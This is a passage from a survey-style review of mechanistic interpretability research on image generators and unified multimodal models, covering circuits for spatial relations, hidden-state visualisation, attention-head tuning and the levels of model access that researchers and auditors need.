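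They inferred the layers' roles from attention. In FLUX.1[dev], image tokens at layer 2 attend broadly across the picture, which suggests that the layer sets the overall structure. At layer 18, image tokens take in most from the attribute word, measured as attention multiplied by the length of the word's value vector. At layer 54, attention between image tokens becomes broad again, which could spread the attribute over the whole picture. Layer 26 shows little attention activity of either kind, so they suggest that MLPs do the processing in the layers that follow. These roles are plausible but rest only on where the layers attend. One could test layer 18's role by blocking its attention to the attribute word and leaving everything else unchanged.

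Three of the four FLUX.1[dev] layers lie beyond block 15, so graphs like those in *DifFRACT* would miss them. The fourth is layer 2, which seems to conflict with *DifFRACT*'s finding that layers 2 and 3 supplied almost no image-stream edges to targets at layer 12 in FLUX.1[schnell]. But the graphs attribute effects only to MLP features, while the patch copies everything the layer produces, including the output of attention, so layer 2 could matter mainly through attention. The studies also used different versions of FLUX.1.

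Chen and colleagues argue that pictures also reinforce stereotypes by changing the text stream. In Stable Diffusion 3, they tracked the text vectors for an occupation alone, with the stereotypical attribute, and with the opposite attribute. The vectors for the occupation alone soon moved closer to those for the stereotypical version. Feedback from the picture could cause this, but the model's layers could also be strengthening associations already present in the text vectors. Preventing text tokens from attending to image tokens would distinguish between the two explanations.

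### How a word becomes a place

In *DifFRACT*, the graph of an image-stream red feature contained text features for "left" when the prompt was "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", and text features for "right" when the objects were swapped. Multiplying the "right" features by 10 and the "left" features by −10 put the red object in the right half of the picture in 85% of 80 images. Multiplying only the "left" features by −10 put it there in 39%. The usable range was narrow, since a factor of 30 on both degraded 59 of the 80 images beyond recognition.

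No clearly interpretable features for location were found in the image stream. The graphs therefore show which words matter, but not how the model turns "left" into a position in the image.

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, answered that question for much smaller models they trained from scratch. Their models follow the design of PixArt, an open diffusion transformer that receives text through cross-attention, as Stable Diffusion's U-Net does. Each of the 10,000 training pictures contained two shapes, one red and one blue, and had a caption such as "square is left of triangle". The largest model has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

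They trained the same kind of transformer with different text encoders. T5, which DeepFloyd also uses, gives each word a vector that reflects the whole sentence. A random encoder gives each word a fixed random vector, and one version adds a code for the word's position in the sentence. The table gives the share of the largest models' pictures that had the right relation, under a lenient criterion.

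| Text encoder | Caption in the trained form (%) | With "the" before the second shape (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with positions | 84.3 | 86.2 |
| Random, without positions | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| T5 | 80.8 | 49.8 |
| CLIP | 75.9 | 78.2 |

Without word positions, "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" give the model the same set of vectors, which doesn't specify which shape goes on top. The model can learn the task even from random word vectors if their positions are included, so it doesn't need a language model to encode the relation first.

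### Two heads or one word

With the random encoder, two cross-attention heads do much of the work. One, in layer 2, connects places on the canvas to relation words. Its score for image position $p$ and a relation word with vector $\mathbf r$ is roughly

$$s(p)=(W_q\,\mathbf e_p)^{\top}(W_k\,\mathbf r),$$

where $\mathbf e_p$ is the code for the position. In a simplified example, the query for each position is a pair of coordinates, such as (1, 1) for the top right corner and (−1, 1) for the top left. If the key for "above" is (0, 1), both top corners score 1 and both bottom corners −1. If "above and to the right" has the key (1, 1), the top right scores 2, the bottom left −2 and the other corners 0. The scores form a smooth gradient that points to where the first shape belongs.

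Image tokens with high scores receive more information from the relation word, which marks them as the place for the first shape. A head in layer 4 then makes the marked tokens attend to the word for that shape, such as "square". The layer-2 head is active from the first denoising step, before any picture has formed, while the layer-4 head is most active in steps 4 to 8 of 14.

Removing the layer-2 head's attention to relation words cut accuracy on relations from 67% to 33%. Removing the layer-4 head's attention to shape words cut accuracy on shapes from 90% to 76%, so other components must also supply shape information. To test whether the heads work in sequence, Wang and colleagues gave the layer-4 head only position codes, with and without the layer-2 head's output added. The layer-4 head attended to "square" at the marked positions only when they added the output.

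The T5 model uses a different circuit. Hiding the relation word from it hardly affected the picture, but hiding the second shape's word cut accuracy on shapes, colour binding and relations by about 50%. T5 has already mixed the relation into that word's vector, and a head in layer 3 turns this part of the vector into a gradient across the canvas. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting the average vector for "lower left" from the second shape's word vector and adding three times the vector for "lower right". The first shape moved to the new side, and both shapes kept their form and colour.

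The T5 model fails when the caption contains an extra "the", perhaps because it reads the relation from one word. The extra "the" shifts T5's vector for the second shape in a direction that the layer-3 head treats partly as a spatial relation. The first shape then appears, on average, 34 pixels to the left of the second in images 128 pixels wide, although the prompts cover all directions equally.

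Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of circuit is brittle because it takes both the relation and the shape from a single word. Their CLIP results count against this as a general rule, because the CLIP model also relies mainly on the word for the second shape, yet adding "the" doesn't hurt it. The brittleness seems to come from how T5's vectors change with the wording, or from the narrow set of captions used for training, rather than from the reliance on one word.

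### What small models allow

The finding that the text encoder determines the circuit required retraining the same transformer with several encoders, which few researchers could afford to do with FLUX.1. Small models also make the results easier to check. A simple program can detect a red square and a blue circle and compare their positions, whereas the FLUX.1 experiments needed people or another model to judge thousands of pictures.

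The formula for $s(p)$ also lets researchers screen every head for spatial gradients without generating a picture, because it needs only the weights, the position codes and a vector for the relation. But in FLUX.1, the vector for "left" changes from block to block and can absorb information from the noisy picture, so there is no fixed vector to put into the formula.

A circuit found in a model trained on two coloured shapes may not exist in a model trained on photographs. Wang and colleagues also tried their methods on PixArt-Sigma, a pre-trained model that is poor at spatial relations. Its accuracy was usable for only 8 of 30 object pairs. For the prompt "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information was in the relation word and some was in the nouns, whereas the small T5 model hardly used the relation word. They also found three heads with suitable gradients, but didn't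 test whether removing them changed the dog's position.

FLUX.1 also uses T5, and FLUX.1's "left" features fire on the whole phrase "red house on the left" rather than on "left" alone. This resembles the mixing in the small T5 model, although joint attention inside FLUX.1 could produce the same pattern. The features' activity in the first block can't be compared directly with activity at layer 7, because each transcoder has its own features. However, a probe for "left" on the vector for "house" at each block would show where the mixing happens.

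## Models that both understand and generate images

A unified model may use the same internal components to understand and generate images, or it may contain two nearly separate systems. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) studied six unified models that share weights between these tasks to different degrees in *The Elephant in the Question*.

Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 each use one transformer both to process text and image tokens and to remove noise during image generation. BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 have a second set of transformer weights for generating images. At every layer, the second set uses the keys and values that the first set computed for the text, so the two sets interact only through attention. Liquid and Janus-Pro generate images one token at a time, with 1,024 tokens per image in Liquid and 576 in Janus-Pro.

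### Drawing a hidden state

When asked "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", four of the models answer "Africa" without mentioning an elephant. To test whether the models represent an elephant as an intermediate step, Braun and colleagues take the hidden state at the word "animal" and substitute it for the state for "thing" in a separate drawing request, "a photo of a thing". The model then draws an elephant. This method, which they call the V-Lens, resembles the logit lens but outputs a picture instead of a word.

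Hidden states at different layers have different averages and spreads, so the method first adjusts the state to suit the layer where it will go. If $h$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and $R$ is the insertion layer, the adjusted state is

$$v=\mu_R+s_R\,\frac{Dx}{\lVert Dx\rVert},\qquad x=h-\mu_\ell,\qquad D=\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_\ell}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is a layer's average state, $\sigma$ is the spread of each coordinate, and $s_R$ is the usual distance of a state from the average at layer $R$. All three are computed from ordinary text, so the method doesn't require training a decoder.

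For example, let $h$ be (7, 3) and both averages be (1, 1), so $x$ is (6, 2). If the spreads are (2, 1) at layer $\ell$ and (1, 2) at layer $R$, rescaling gives (3, 4), which has length 5. With $s_R=10$, the method doubles this to (6, 8), adds the average, and inserts the result, (7, 9).

On new questions about unnamed objects, three models using the V-Lens drew the right object 33% of the time on average, compared with 25% when the hidden state was copied unchanged and 3% when the bare word was written into the request. The hidden state therefore matters a great deal, but the V-Lens formula matters less than these averages suggest. It beat copying only on Show-o2, which drew 15 objects correctly instead of 8, while BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 scored the same either way. On words with two meanings, copying did slightly better overall.

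Varying the insertion layer also shows when each model's image generation depends on the text. The researchers inserted the states of 12 common nouns at various layers and checked whether the nouns appeared in the pictures. In Show-o2, all 12 appeared even when their states were inserted at the last layer. In HunyuanImage-3.0, none appeared when the states were inserted at layer 21 of 32 or later. Both models use one transformer for everything, so sharing weights doesn't by itself determine when text information reaches the picture.

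### One word, two pictures

An elephant could appear simply because the model associates the word "animal" with elephants. To rule this out, Braun and colleagues read the same word in two contexts and counted a success only if both pictures were right. In one test the word has two meanings, such as a furry bat asleep in an attic and a wooden bat among baseball equipment. In the other, two descriptions of unnamed objects end in the same word, such as "trunk", which should produce an elephant for one description and a tree for the other. Three VLMs judged the pictures, and human raters agreed with them on at least 88% of a sample.

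| Model | Words with two meanings (of 20) | Pairs of unnamed objects (of 30) | p-value for unnamed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o2 | 15 | 8 | 0.004 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 15 | 6 | 0.016 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 15 | 4 | 0.064 |
| BAGEL | 12.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Liquid | 12 | not tested | |
| Janus-Pro | 11.5 | not tested | |

The scores for words with two meanings are far above chance in all six models. For unnamed objects, BAGEL's 2 out of 30 can't be distinguished from chance, and neither can SenseNova-U1's 4 at the 0.05 threshold. The researchers estimated chance by randomly swapping the two correct answers within each pair. With only two successes, random swapping leaves both in place a quarter of the time, so the p-value is 0.25. The published chance levels also imply that no model drew a pair the wrong way round. BAGEL's two successes are too few to support a conclusion, but they don't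 count against the method.

Scores were much higher on a second set of 16 questions. For each of five models, the lens recovered the unnamed object at the last word of the description in at least two thirds of the questions the model answered correctly. But these questions had no matched partners. One is about "the animal that spins webs", and the lens reads the state at "webs", a word that suggests a spider in almost any context. The paired test is therefore a better measure of how well the lens shows what a model has inferred.

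What the lens shows also depends on the layer. Just before Show-o2 answers, the lens shows the unnamed object in 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and in none at layer 27. The lens still works at layer 27, since it shows the same objects at both layers when a plain sentence names them. This fits a model that first represents the object, such as an elephant, and then the answer, "Africa", but it doesn't prove that the answer depends on representing the object.

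Text and image readouts of the same states can disagree. At the insertion layer, the logit lens showed the object's name at the last word of the description in at most one question per model. At later tokens in HunyuanImage-3.0, the logit lens showed the name in 8 of 12 questions, while the V-Lens showed the object in only one.

Every hidden state in these experiments came from a word in a text, not from an image, so the experiments provide limited evidence about image understanding. They show that a model's image-generation components can use what it represents while reading a sentence. This is a more modest finding, because every request for an image is itself a sentence. Inserting the hidden state of a visual token would test more directly whether image understanding and image generation share a format.

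### Training a state through its picture

The lens often fails even when the model clearly has the information. In "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it," the state at "it" should produce an image of a sandwich, or of a candle if the verb is "lit". BAGEL didn't draw both objects correctly for any of 20 such sentence pairs, although it can usually name the right one.

Lens tuning trains the model to make such states drawable. The researchers add small trainable adapters to the layers before the insertion point and freeze everything else. For a target picture $z$ and random noise $\epsilon$, they mix the two into $z_t=(1-t)z+t\epsilon$ and minimise

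$$\mathbb E\,\big\lVert f(z_t,t,c(h_\theta))-(\epsilon-z)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the frozen drawing network and $c(h_\theta)$ is the drawing request containing the state to be trained. This is the model's ordinary drawing loss, but the only way to reduce it is to change the state at "it".

The table compares lens tuning with two other kinds of training, on texts the models had not seen. "Drawn" is the share of pairs in which the lens showed both objects, and "named" is the share of texts for which the model gave the right noun.

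| Training | BAGEL, drawn (%) | BAGEL, named (%) | SenseNova-U1, drawn (%) | SenseNova-U1, named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 78 | 11 | 83 |
| To name the object in text | 2 | 97 | 16 | 97 |
| Lens tuning | 86 | 74 | 94 | 92 |
| To make the state of "it" resemble the noun's | 68 | 54 | 85 | 5 |

Readability and answer accuracy can each improve without the other. Training on text made the answers nearly perfect but left the lens pictures almost as bad as before. Making the state resemble the noun's gave good lens pictures but ruined SenseNova-U1's answers. Lens tuning also did little for ordinary drawing. Given the full text followed by "A photo of it.", BAGEL drew both objects correctly in 9% of pairs after tuning, up from 1%. A state can therefore produce the right picture through the lens without the model using that information elsewhere.

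Another experiment tested whether changing what a state shows can change an answer. The models answered questions about 80 short stories, such as whether a slice of white bread is white or brown after going into a toaster. Lens tuning with pictures of the right outcome raised Show-o2's score on these same stories from 36.3% to 49.6%, while tuning with pictures of the wrong outcome left it at 34.6%. This suggests that the content of the pictures mattered in Show-o2. It mattered little in HunyuanImage-3.0, where pictures of the right outcome raised the score from 40.0% to 50.8% and pictures of the wrong outcome raised it to 47.5%.

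The transfer test comes closest to showing causation. Braun and colleagues ran the original Show-o2 on a second set of 56 stories, replacing the hidden states of each story's subject at every layer with those from a lens-tuned copy. Correct answers rose from 41 to between 47 and 49. Since nothing else changed, the tuned states must account for part of the improvement.

However, this doesn't show that the pictured content caused the improvement, because training could have changed other information in those states. The researchers acknowledge that they did not run a control with states from a copy trained on different pictures. When they replaced only the state entering layer 27, the one the lens turns into a picture in Show-o2, the answers did not improve. This is unsurprising because hardly any computation remains after that layer, but it means the improvement came from replacing the earlier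 states.

### Attention heads for reading and drawing

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Unified VLMs*, looked at single attention heads in Janus-1.3B, a smaller relative of Janus-Pro, and Muddit, which fills in masked tokens over several steps. When drawing, both models can use the same kind of guidance as Stable Diffusion, with one run that has the prompt and one that doesn't. For each head the researchers measured

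$$\delta=\lVert h_{\text{pos}}-h_{\text{neg}}\rVert,$$

the distance between its activations in the two runs. To study reading, they compared a caption written from a clean picture with one written from a noisy copy.

In both tasks, some heads responded strongly to the change and others barely did. In Janus, the ranking of heads was almost the same for different prompts, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 for drawing and 0.96 for reading. Part of this stability may be trivial, because the score isn't adjusted for the size of a head's activations, so a head with large activations can rank high on every prompt. In Muddit, the correlation for reading fell from 0.97 at the first step of the run to 0.67 at the last.

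Luo and colleagues conclude that specialised heads are an intrinsic property of unified models. But they ranked the heads separately for image understanding and image generation and don't report how much the two rankings overlap, so their results don't show whether the same heads serve both. Correlating the two rankings would be an easy first check, since the measurements already exist.

They also used the rankings to improve the models, by replacing a head's activation in the prompted run with

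$$h_{\text{neg}}+s\,(h_{\text{pos}}-h_{\text{neg}}).$$

If the two activations are 1 and 3, then $s=0.4$ gives 1.8, which weakens the head's response to the prompt. For image generation, they weakened the heads that responded least, on the theory that those responses were mostly noise. They measured quality with FID, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. FID fell from 20.90 to 16.29 in Muddit and from 10.51 to 9.92 in Janus.

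On animal pictures from Muddit, weakening the chosen half of the heads gave an FID of 30.41 (lower is better), compared with 39.31 for a random half. Weakening every head in the last 14 blocks gave 30.71, so most of the benefit comes from choosing the right layers. In Janus, the weakly responding heads were mostly in the first layers instead.

Head tuning is useful mainly for generating images. To improve image understanding, Luo and colleagues strengthened the heads that responded most. Janus's accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, rose to 86.5%, from 85.9% with the same guidance but no tuned heads. Its score on the hallucination questions in the MME benchmark rose from 466.67 to 475.00 out of 800, a difference of only a few questions, after they searched for the best setting on those same questions. Muddit did not improve.

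Token-by-token generators must also fit each new token to those already generated. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understand Before You Generate*, examined attention in LlamaGen-B, which generates images from ImageNet category labels. At every layer and step they show, the model attended most to the label and the tokens next to the current one. Neighbouring patches usually look alike, so this is an efficient way to predict the next token, but small errors can accumulate.

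The researchers also tested how well a probe could identify the category from the model's activations when the model wasn't given the label. Accuracy rose as more of the picture became available, then fell after about step 192 of 256. They infer that the model loses track of the picture as a whole, but the last rows may instead need less information about the category. Training that hid random parts of the attention map and made features more consistent raised the probe's accuracy from 21.0% to 55.2%, and FID improved from 31.35 to 26.58 after 50 passes through the data. Because this training changed several things at once, it doesn't show that the focus on neighbours caused the original weakness.

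LlamaGen-B can't answer questions and takes a label rather than a sentence as input, so Liquid and Janus-Pro may distribute their attention differently. Blocking their attention to distant image tokens, and then to the prompt, would show how much each contributes to the generated image.

### Whether shared weights bring shared knowledge

If understanding and generating images use the same knowledge, training a model on one should help with the other. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models that take in and produce pixels directly, without a ready-made vision encoder. All the models started from the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model, so the researchers could vary which weights the two tasks shared.

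The table compares models trained on one task with models trained on both. The visual score averages perception and spatial benchmarks, GenEval2 measures whether a picture matches its prompt, and HPSv3 predicts human preference.

| Weights | Training | Visual score | GenEval2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all tokens | One task | 60.72 | 51.16 | 7.05 |
| | Both tasks | 61.77 | 51.03 | 5.92 |
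| Separate for all image tokens | One task | 59.54 | 57.55 | 7.72 |
| | Both tasks | 57.49 | 63.47 | 7.97 |
| Separate only for the picture being drawn | Both tasks | 62.38 | 63.96 | 7.90 |

With fully shared weights, training on image generation improved the model's image understanding, but training on understanding made the generated images less attractive. This pattern reversed when all image tokens used a separate set of weights. The third arrangement, which resembles BAGEL's, avoided both declines. That model was also trained partly on reconstructing masked images, so the arrangement of weights may not explain its whole advantage.

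Probes suggested that training the fully shared model on both tasks made its image features better for recognising objects, outlining them and estimating depth, mostly in the early and middle layers. They also suggested that joint training in the second arrangement made the features of generated images more similar to those of their captions.

Wu and colleagues then used the third arrangement to train on pairs of related tasks. In one pair, the model wrote the SVG code for an icon, which is a list of drawing commands, and drew an icon from its code. Training on both tasks raised the score for writing code from 80.64 to 81.70 and the score for drawing from 80.21 to 86.52. Both tasks used the same 359,000 icons, so the gains didn't come from seeing new ones. For tasks about three-dimensional space, joint training improved scores on eight of nine reading benchmarks and all five measures of drawing.

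So knowledge can transfer between understanding images and generating them, even when the generation weights are separate. It may pass through the shared text weights or through attention to the input image. Sharing every weight produced the worst generated images here.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Zekas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether finished models can recognise and draw the same facts. Its benchmark, XTC-Bench, lists facts about 2,000 photographs, such as a car being red. A model answers questions about each photograph and draws a new picture from a description of it. If $u$ and $g$ are the model's scores from 0 to 1 for recognising and drawing a fact, their agreement is $1-|g-u|$. For example, a model that scores 1 for recognising the red car and 0.4 for drawing it has an agreement of 0.4 for that fact.

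Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average agreement, 0.706, followed by BAGEL at 0.675. These scores are hard to interpret because failing at both tasks also counts as agreement. MMaDA, a diffusion model for both text and images, scored 0.630, but only 0.144 when the researchers weighted agreement by accuracy.

High accuracy also produces agreement by itself. BAGEL scored about 72% on each task. If every score were 0 or 1 and the two tasks were unrelated, its agreement would be about 0.60. Partial credit and facts that are easy for any model could account for much of the remaining difference. A useful baseline would pair one model's drawings with another model's answers.

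Wang and colleagues attribute consistency to how closely the training objectives for the two tasks are linked. Their comparison is weak evidence for this, since the models also differ in data and general ability, and one of the three families contains only MMaDA. BAGEL, which uses separate weights to generate images, scored 0.569 on the accuracy-weighted measure, while Show-o2 scored 0.333. This is evidence against the simpler idea that sharing more weights makes a model more consistent.

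None of these studies traces a full circuit across both abilities. In Show-o2, researchers could find the components that carry "red" from a picture of a cube to the answer and those that carry "red" from a prompt to a generated image of a cube, then swap them between the two tasks, much as Nikankin and colleagues did with picture and text versions of a task. In BAGEL, any shared components would have to be in the weights that process the prompt, because the model generates the image with its second set of weights.

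## What weights, source code and narrower access let researchers do

To swap the components for "red" between reading and drawing in Show-o2, researchers would need to change the model's activations, but they wouldn't need a copy of its weights. The developer could run the experiment on its own servers and send back the results. Several arrangements like this give more access than a chat window but less than a full release. In the table, "if offered" means that the operator of a remote service decides whether to offer it.

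| Access | Probe and patch activations | Compute gradients | Train SAEs or transcoders | Read weights | Edit weights | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | No | Crude estimates, for inputs only | No | No | No | No |
| Output probabilities | No | Better estimates, for inputs only | No | No | No | No |
| Remote reading and changing of activations | Yes | If offered | If offered | If offered | If offered | Fine-tuning, if offered |
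| Weights without code | After rewriting the code | After rewriting the code | After rewriting the code | Yes | Yes, but without testing the result | After rewriting the code |
| Weights and code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning, or training on other data |
| Weights, code, training data and checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough compute |

The usual names for these levels are imprecise. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call access to outputs "black-box", limited access to internals "grey-box" and full access "white-box". Their grey-box level can include neuron activations, but their table of techniques excludes mechanistic interpretability from it. The term "grey-box" therefore doesn't specify whether an auditor could patch activations.

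The next table gives the least access each case would have needed, though most of the researchers had the weights and the code.

| Case | Least access for the main experiments | Experiments that needed more |
|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors in InceptionV1 | Weights and code | |
| Concepts and written words in CLIP | Remote activations | Weights, to compute where later heads send a neuron's output |
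| Objects in LLaVA | Remote activations | |
| Binding in Qwen2-VL | Remote activations | |
| Picture and text circuits | Remote activations and gradients | |
| Attribution graphs for Gemma 3 | Remote activations, gradients and transcoder training | |
| Stable Diffusion | Remote activations | Weights, to split heads into components and to rewrite matrices |
| FLUX.1 and smaller diffusion transformers | Remote activations, gradients and transcoder training | Training from scratch, to compare text encoders |
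| Unified models | Remote activations | Training from scratch, to compare shared and separate weights |

Only three of the nine cases required reading or editing the original weights, and many of the others didn't require the researcher to see the activations. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) points out that someone can ablate part of a model without knowing that part's original values, or train a probe on activations without viewing them. In the experiment with the cat and the dog, a service could copy the head's output from one run to the other and return only the new difference in logits.

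Commercial services rarely offered this kind of access. Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers on AI safety in April 2023, 25 of them about interpretability. Of those, 14 studied models from the researchers' own organisation, nine studied open models and two used a mixture. None relied only on a commercial interface. The sample overrepresents AI companies because it started from their publications, but it supports the view that interpretability research needs an unusual degree of access to models.

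### What the code adds

A weight file contains a model's matrices but not all the operations that use them, and the code also prepares the image first. The code for Gemma 3's Pan & Scan, for example, crops an image only when necessary, up to a maximum number of crops. Each crop goes through the encoder separately, so the hundredth visual token may represent a different part of the image from one run to the next. Researchers who patch tokens by position have to account for this.

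In many transformers, the code also encodes position by rotating each query and key by an angle calculated from the token's place in the sequence with a fixed formula. A researcher who wants to edit the keys before this rotation, as in the swap of position IDs in Qwen2-VL, needs to know where the code applies it.

In an image generator, the code sets the strength of guidance and the noise schedule, which determines how much noise each step should remove. Suppose Stable Diffusion predicts a noise value of 1 without the prompt and 3 with it. With the same weights, a guidance strength of 1 gives 3, while a strength of 7.5 gives 1 + 7.5 × 2 = 16. The schedule also matters for interpretation, because step 4 of 30 and step 4 of 4 involve very different amounts of noise.

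Attention masks determine which tokens can attend to which. In Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, while the rest of the sequence can attend only to earlier tokens. If a cat's face covers image tokens 10 and 50 and the question comes after the picture, token 10 can receive information from token 50, but neither can receive any from the question. In the smaller model that *PaliGemma* (2024) describes, image tokens can also attend to the prompt, so they can change according to the task. The mask is easy to overlook because the same attention weight matrices would run under either rule.

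Tools written for language models normally let each token attend only to earlier ones. On Gemma 3, such a tool would compute wrong activations from the first layer onwards, and its attribution graphs would have no edges from later tokens to earlier ones, such as from token 50 to token 10. The error terms wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the tool would calculate them from the same faulty run. Tracing circuits in Gemma 3, as Yang and colleagues did, therefore requires a tool that reproduces both the model's two-way attention and its local attention, which restricts five of every six layers to a limited window. A simple check is to compare the tool's logits with those from the developer's code on the same picture.

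The mask also limits which explanations are possible. In Gemma 3, a visual token's state can't depend on a question that follows it, so the model must select the relevant part of the image at later positions. In PaliGemma, some of that selection could happen at the visual tokens.

### Why a mechanism was learned

Weights and code describe the finished model but not how it got that way. In FLUX.1, text features for "stop sign" increase the activity of a feature for red. This could be because white stop signs were rare in the training pictures, because captions linked the sign with red, or because the text encoder already made the connection. A researcher could count white stop signs in the training data, or use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to find out when the link appeared. But proving the cause would require retraining the model on altered data.

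Guessing how a model was trained can lead researchers to explain its behaviour wrongly. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with reinforcement learning from people's ratings. Credible sources later told the author that the developer hadn't, so the explanation no longer applied. One of the 12 researchers they interviewed said that without the training data, it is hard to know whether a worrying behaviour was in the data or the model generalised to it.

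Researchers can also find problems in the training data that no experiment on activations would establish. Casper and colleagues cite two studies that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content in widely used training datasets.

Weights and model code also don't necessarily cover the whole product. In a hosted image generator, a separate filter may block a prompt even if the model could draw the picture. Someone who sees only the refusal can't tell whether it came from the filter or the model.

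### Arguments for wider access and for limits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than a model's outputs. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, can't rule failures out. Gradients with respect to the pixels find misleading images far more effectively than an unguided search. Outputs also reveal little about which part of the system failed. In the attacks on CLIP, output probabilities were enough to show that a written "iPod" misleads the model, but researchers needed access to its activations to find that a few attention heads carry information about the word, which suggested a remedy.

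They are more optimistic about probes than the evidence on images warrants. If a probe couldn't tell from a language model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, for example, they would take this as fairly strong evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. But the probe could be too weak to detect the information. Similarly, the logit lens found little recognisable content in early visual tokens where LatentLens found plenty.

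*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access. Black-box tests work on any architecture, carry fewer risks than deeper access and measure how the system would behave in practice, whereas an ablation tests an altered model that nobody uses. This is a good reason to keep testing outputs, but it doesn't make tests that need deeper access redundant.

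In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right about code by itself, since an image classifier's code can't recognise a cat without the weights, but that isn't a reason to withhold both the code and the weights.

Developers have several reasons for limiting access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) discuss leaks of trade secrets, misuse by evaluators, and the staff time needed to provide access safely. Even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack.

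Activations can reveal much more. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a secret matrix $W$ to give $y=Wx$. A researcher who records both vectors at many positions can place them side by side as the columns of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Then

$$Y=WX,\qquad W=YX^{-1},$$

provided that there are as many independent inputs as $x$ has entries. In Gemma-3-4B, a residual-stream vector has 2,560 entries and a picture supplies 256 visual tokens, so ten pictures could in principle provide enough pairs to recover a matrix that reads from it. Real inputs may be nearly dependent, and rounding adds errors, so an attacker would probably need more. Still, this is an amount of data that an ordinary experiment might collect. A service that returns only a difference in logits gives away far less.

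As safeguards, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or in a secure room at the developer's offices, as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Auditors could also design their tests on a mock model before the developer runs them on the real one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats as unsolved the problem of balancing useful access with protection from theft and misuse.

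### Experiments on a shared copy

Remote experiments on open models are already practical. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents nnsight, a programming library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs experiments on models it keeps loaded.

The researcher writes ordinary Python code that specifies a point in the model and what to read or change there. The nnsight library records this code as a graph of operations instead of running it immediately. Some connections in the graph take values out of the model's computation, and others put new values in. The library sends the graph to NDIF, which carries out the operations between the model's own steps and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

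The graph can't contain loops, so a value from layer 20 can't change layer 15 in the same run. Back-patching, which moves states from later layers into earlier ones, would need two runs, as it does on a local machine. Researchers can also use nnsight to compute gradients, change weights and train added components, which covers nearly everything in the cases except training large models from scratch.

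NDIF lets many researchers share one loaded copy of a model, so they don't each need the hardware to run it. A language model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory to run. But NDIF serves models whose weights are already public, so it doesn't give researchers access to closed models. The developer of a closed model could offer a similar service, but code that can save any value could also export the weights. To prevent this, the developer would have to restrict what the code can return, which would probably rule out some legitimate experiments.

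### What outside evaluators receive

As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

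- Access Level 1 gives evaluators black-box access and minimal information about the model.
- Access Level 2 adds output probabilities, some fine-tuning and the ability to observe activations.
- Access Level 3 allows evaluators to view and change internal states, compute gradients, and train with their own loss function.

Probing would be possible from Level 2, but patching and attribution graphs would need Level 3. Charnock and colleagues believe that their levels match the three standards that the Code calls "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. If they are right, a company could meet the first standard without allowing any of the experiments on activations.

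Time is another limit. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. A week might be enough to patch a few components with existing tools, but it would be much harder to train transcoders for an unfamiliar model, check them and label their features in that time.

These arrangements are for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and they don't obviously help an academic who wants to know how a closed model draws a stop sign. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act required developers to test their models but set no minimum conditions for outside research, while proposals in the UK and US were non-binding. Security remains a concern for any such scheme. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel,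 Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports on a taskforce at RUSI, a British security think tank, in which AI companies, evaluators and security specialists examined the risks.

### From open models to closed ones

Findings from open models would matter more if closed models worked in the same way. Some evidence comes from image features that recur across networks. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight vision models, including CLIP, a standard image classifier and three image generators. The generators produced images, which the other models then processed, so that the researchers could compare how two neurons responded at the same places in the same pictures. Their measure was the correlation

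$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two neurons' activations at place $i$. Activations of 0, 2 and 4 in one model and 1, 2 and 3 in another have a correlation of 1, although their scales differ. The researchers kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches.

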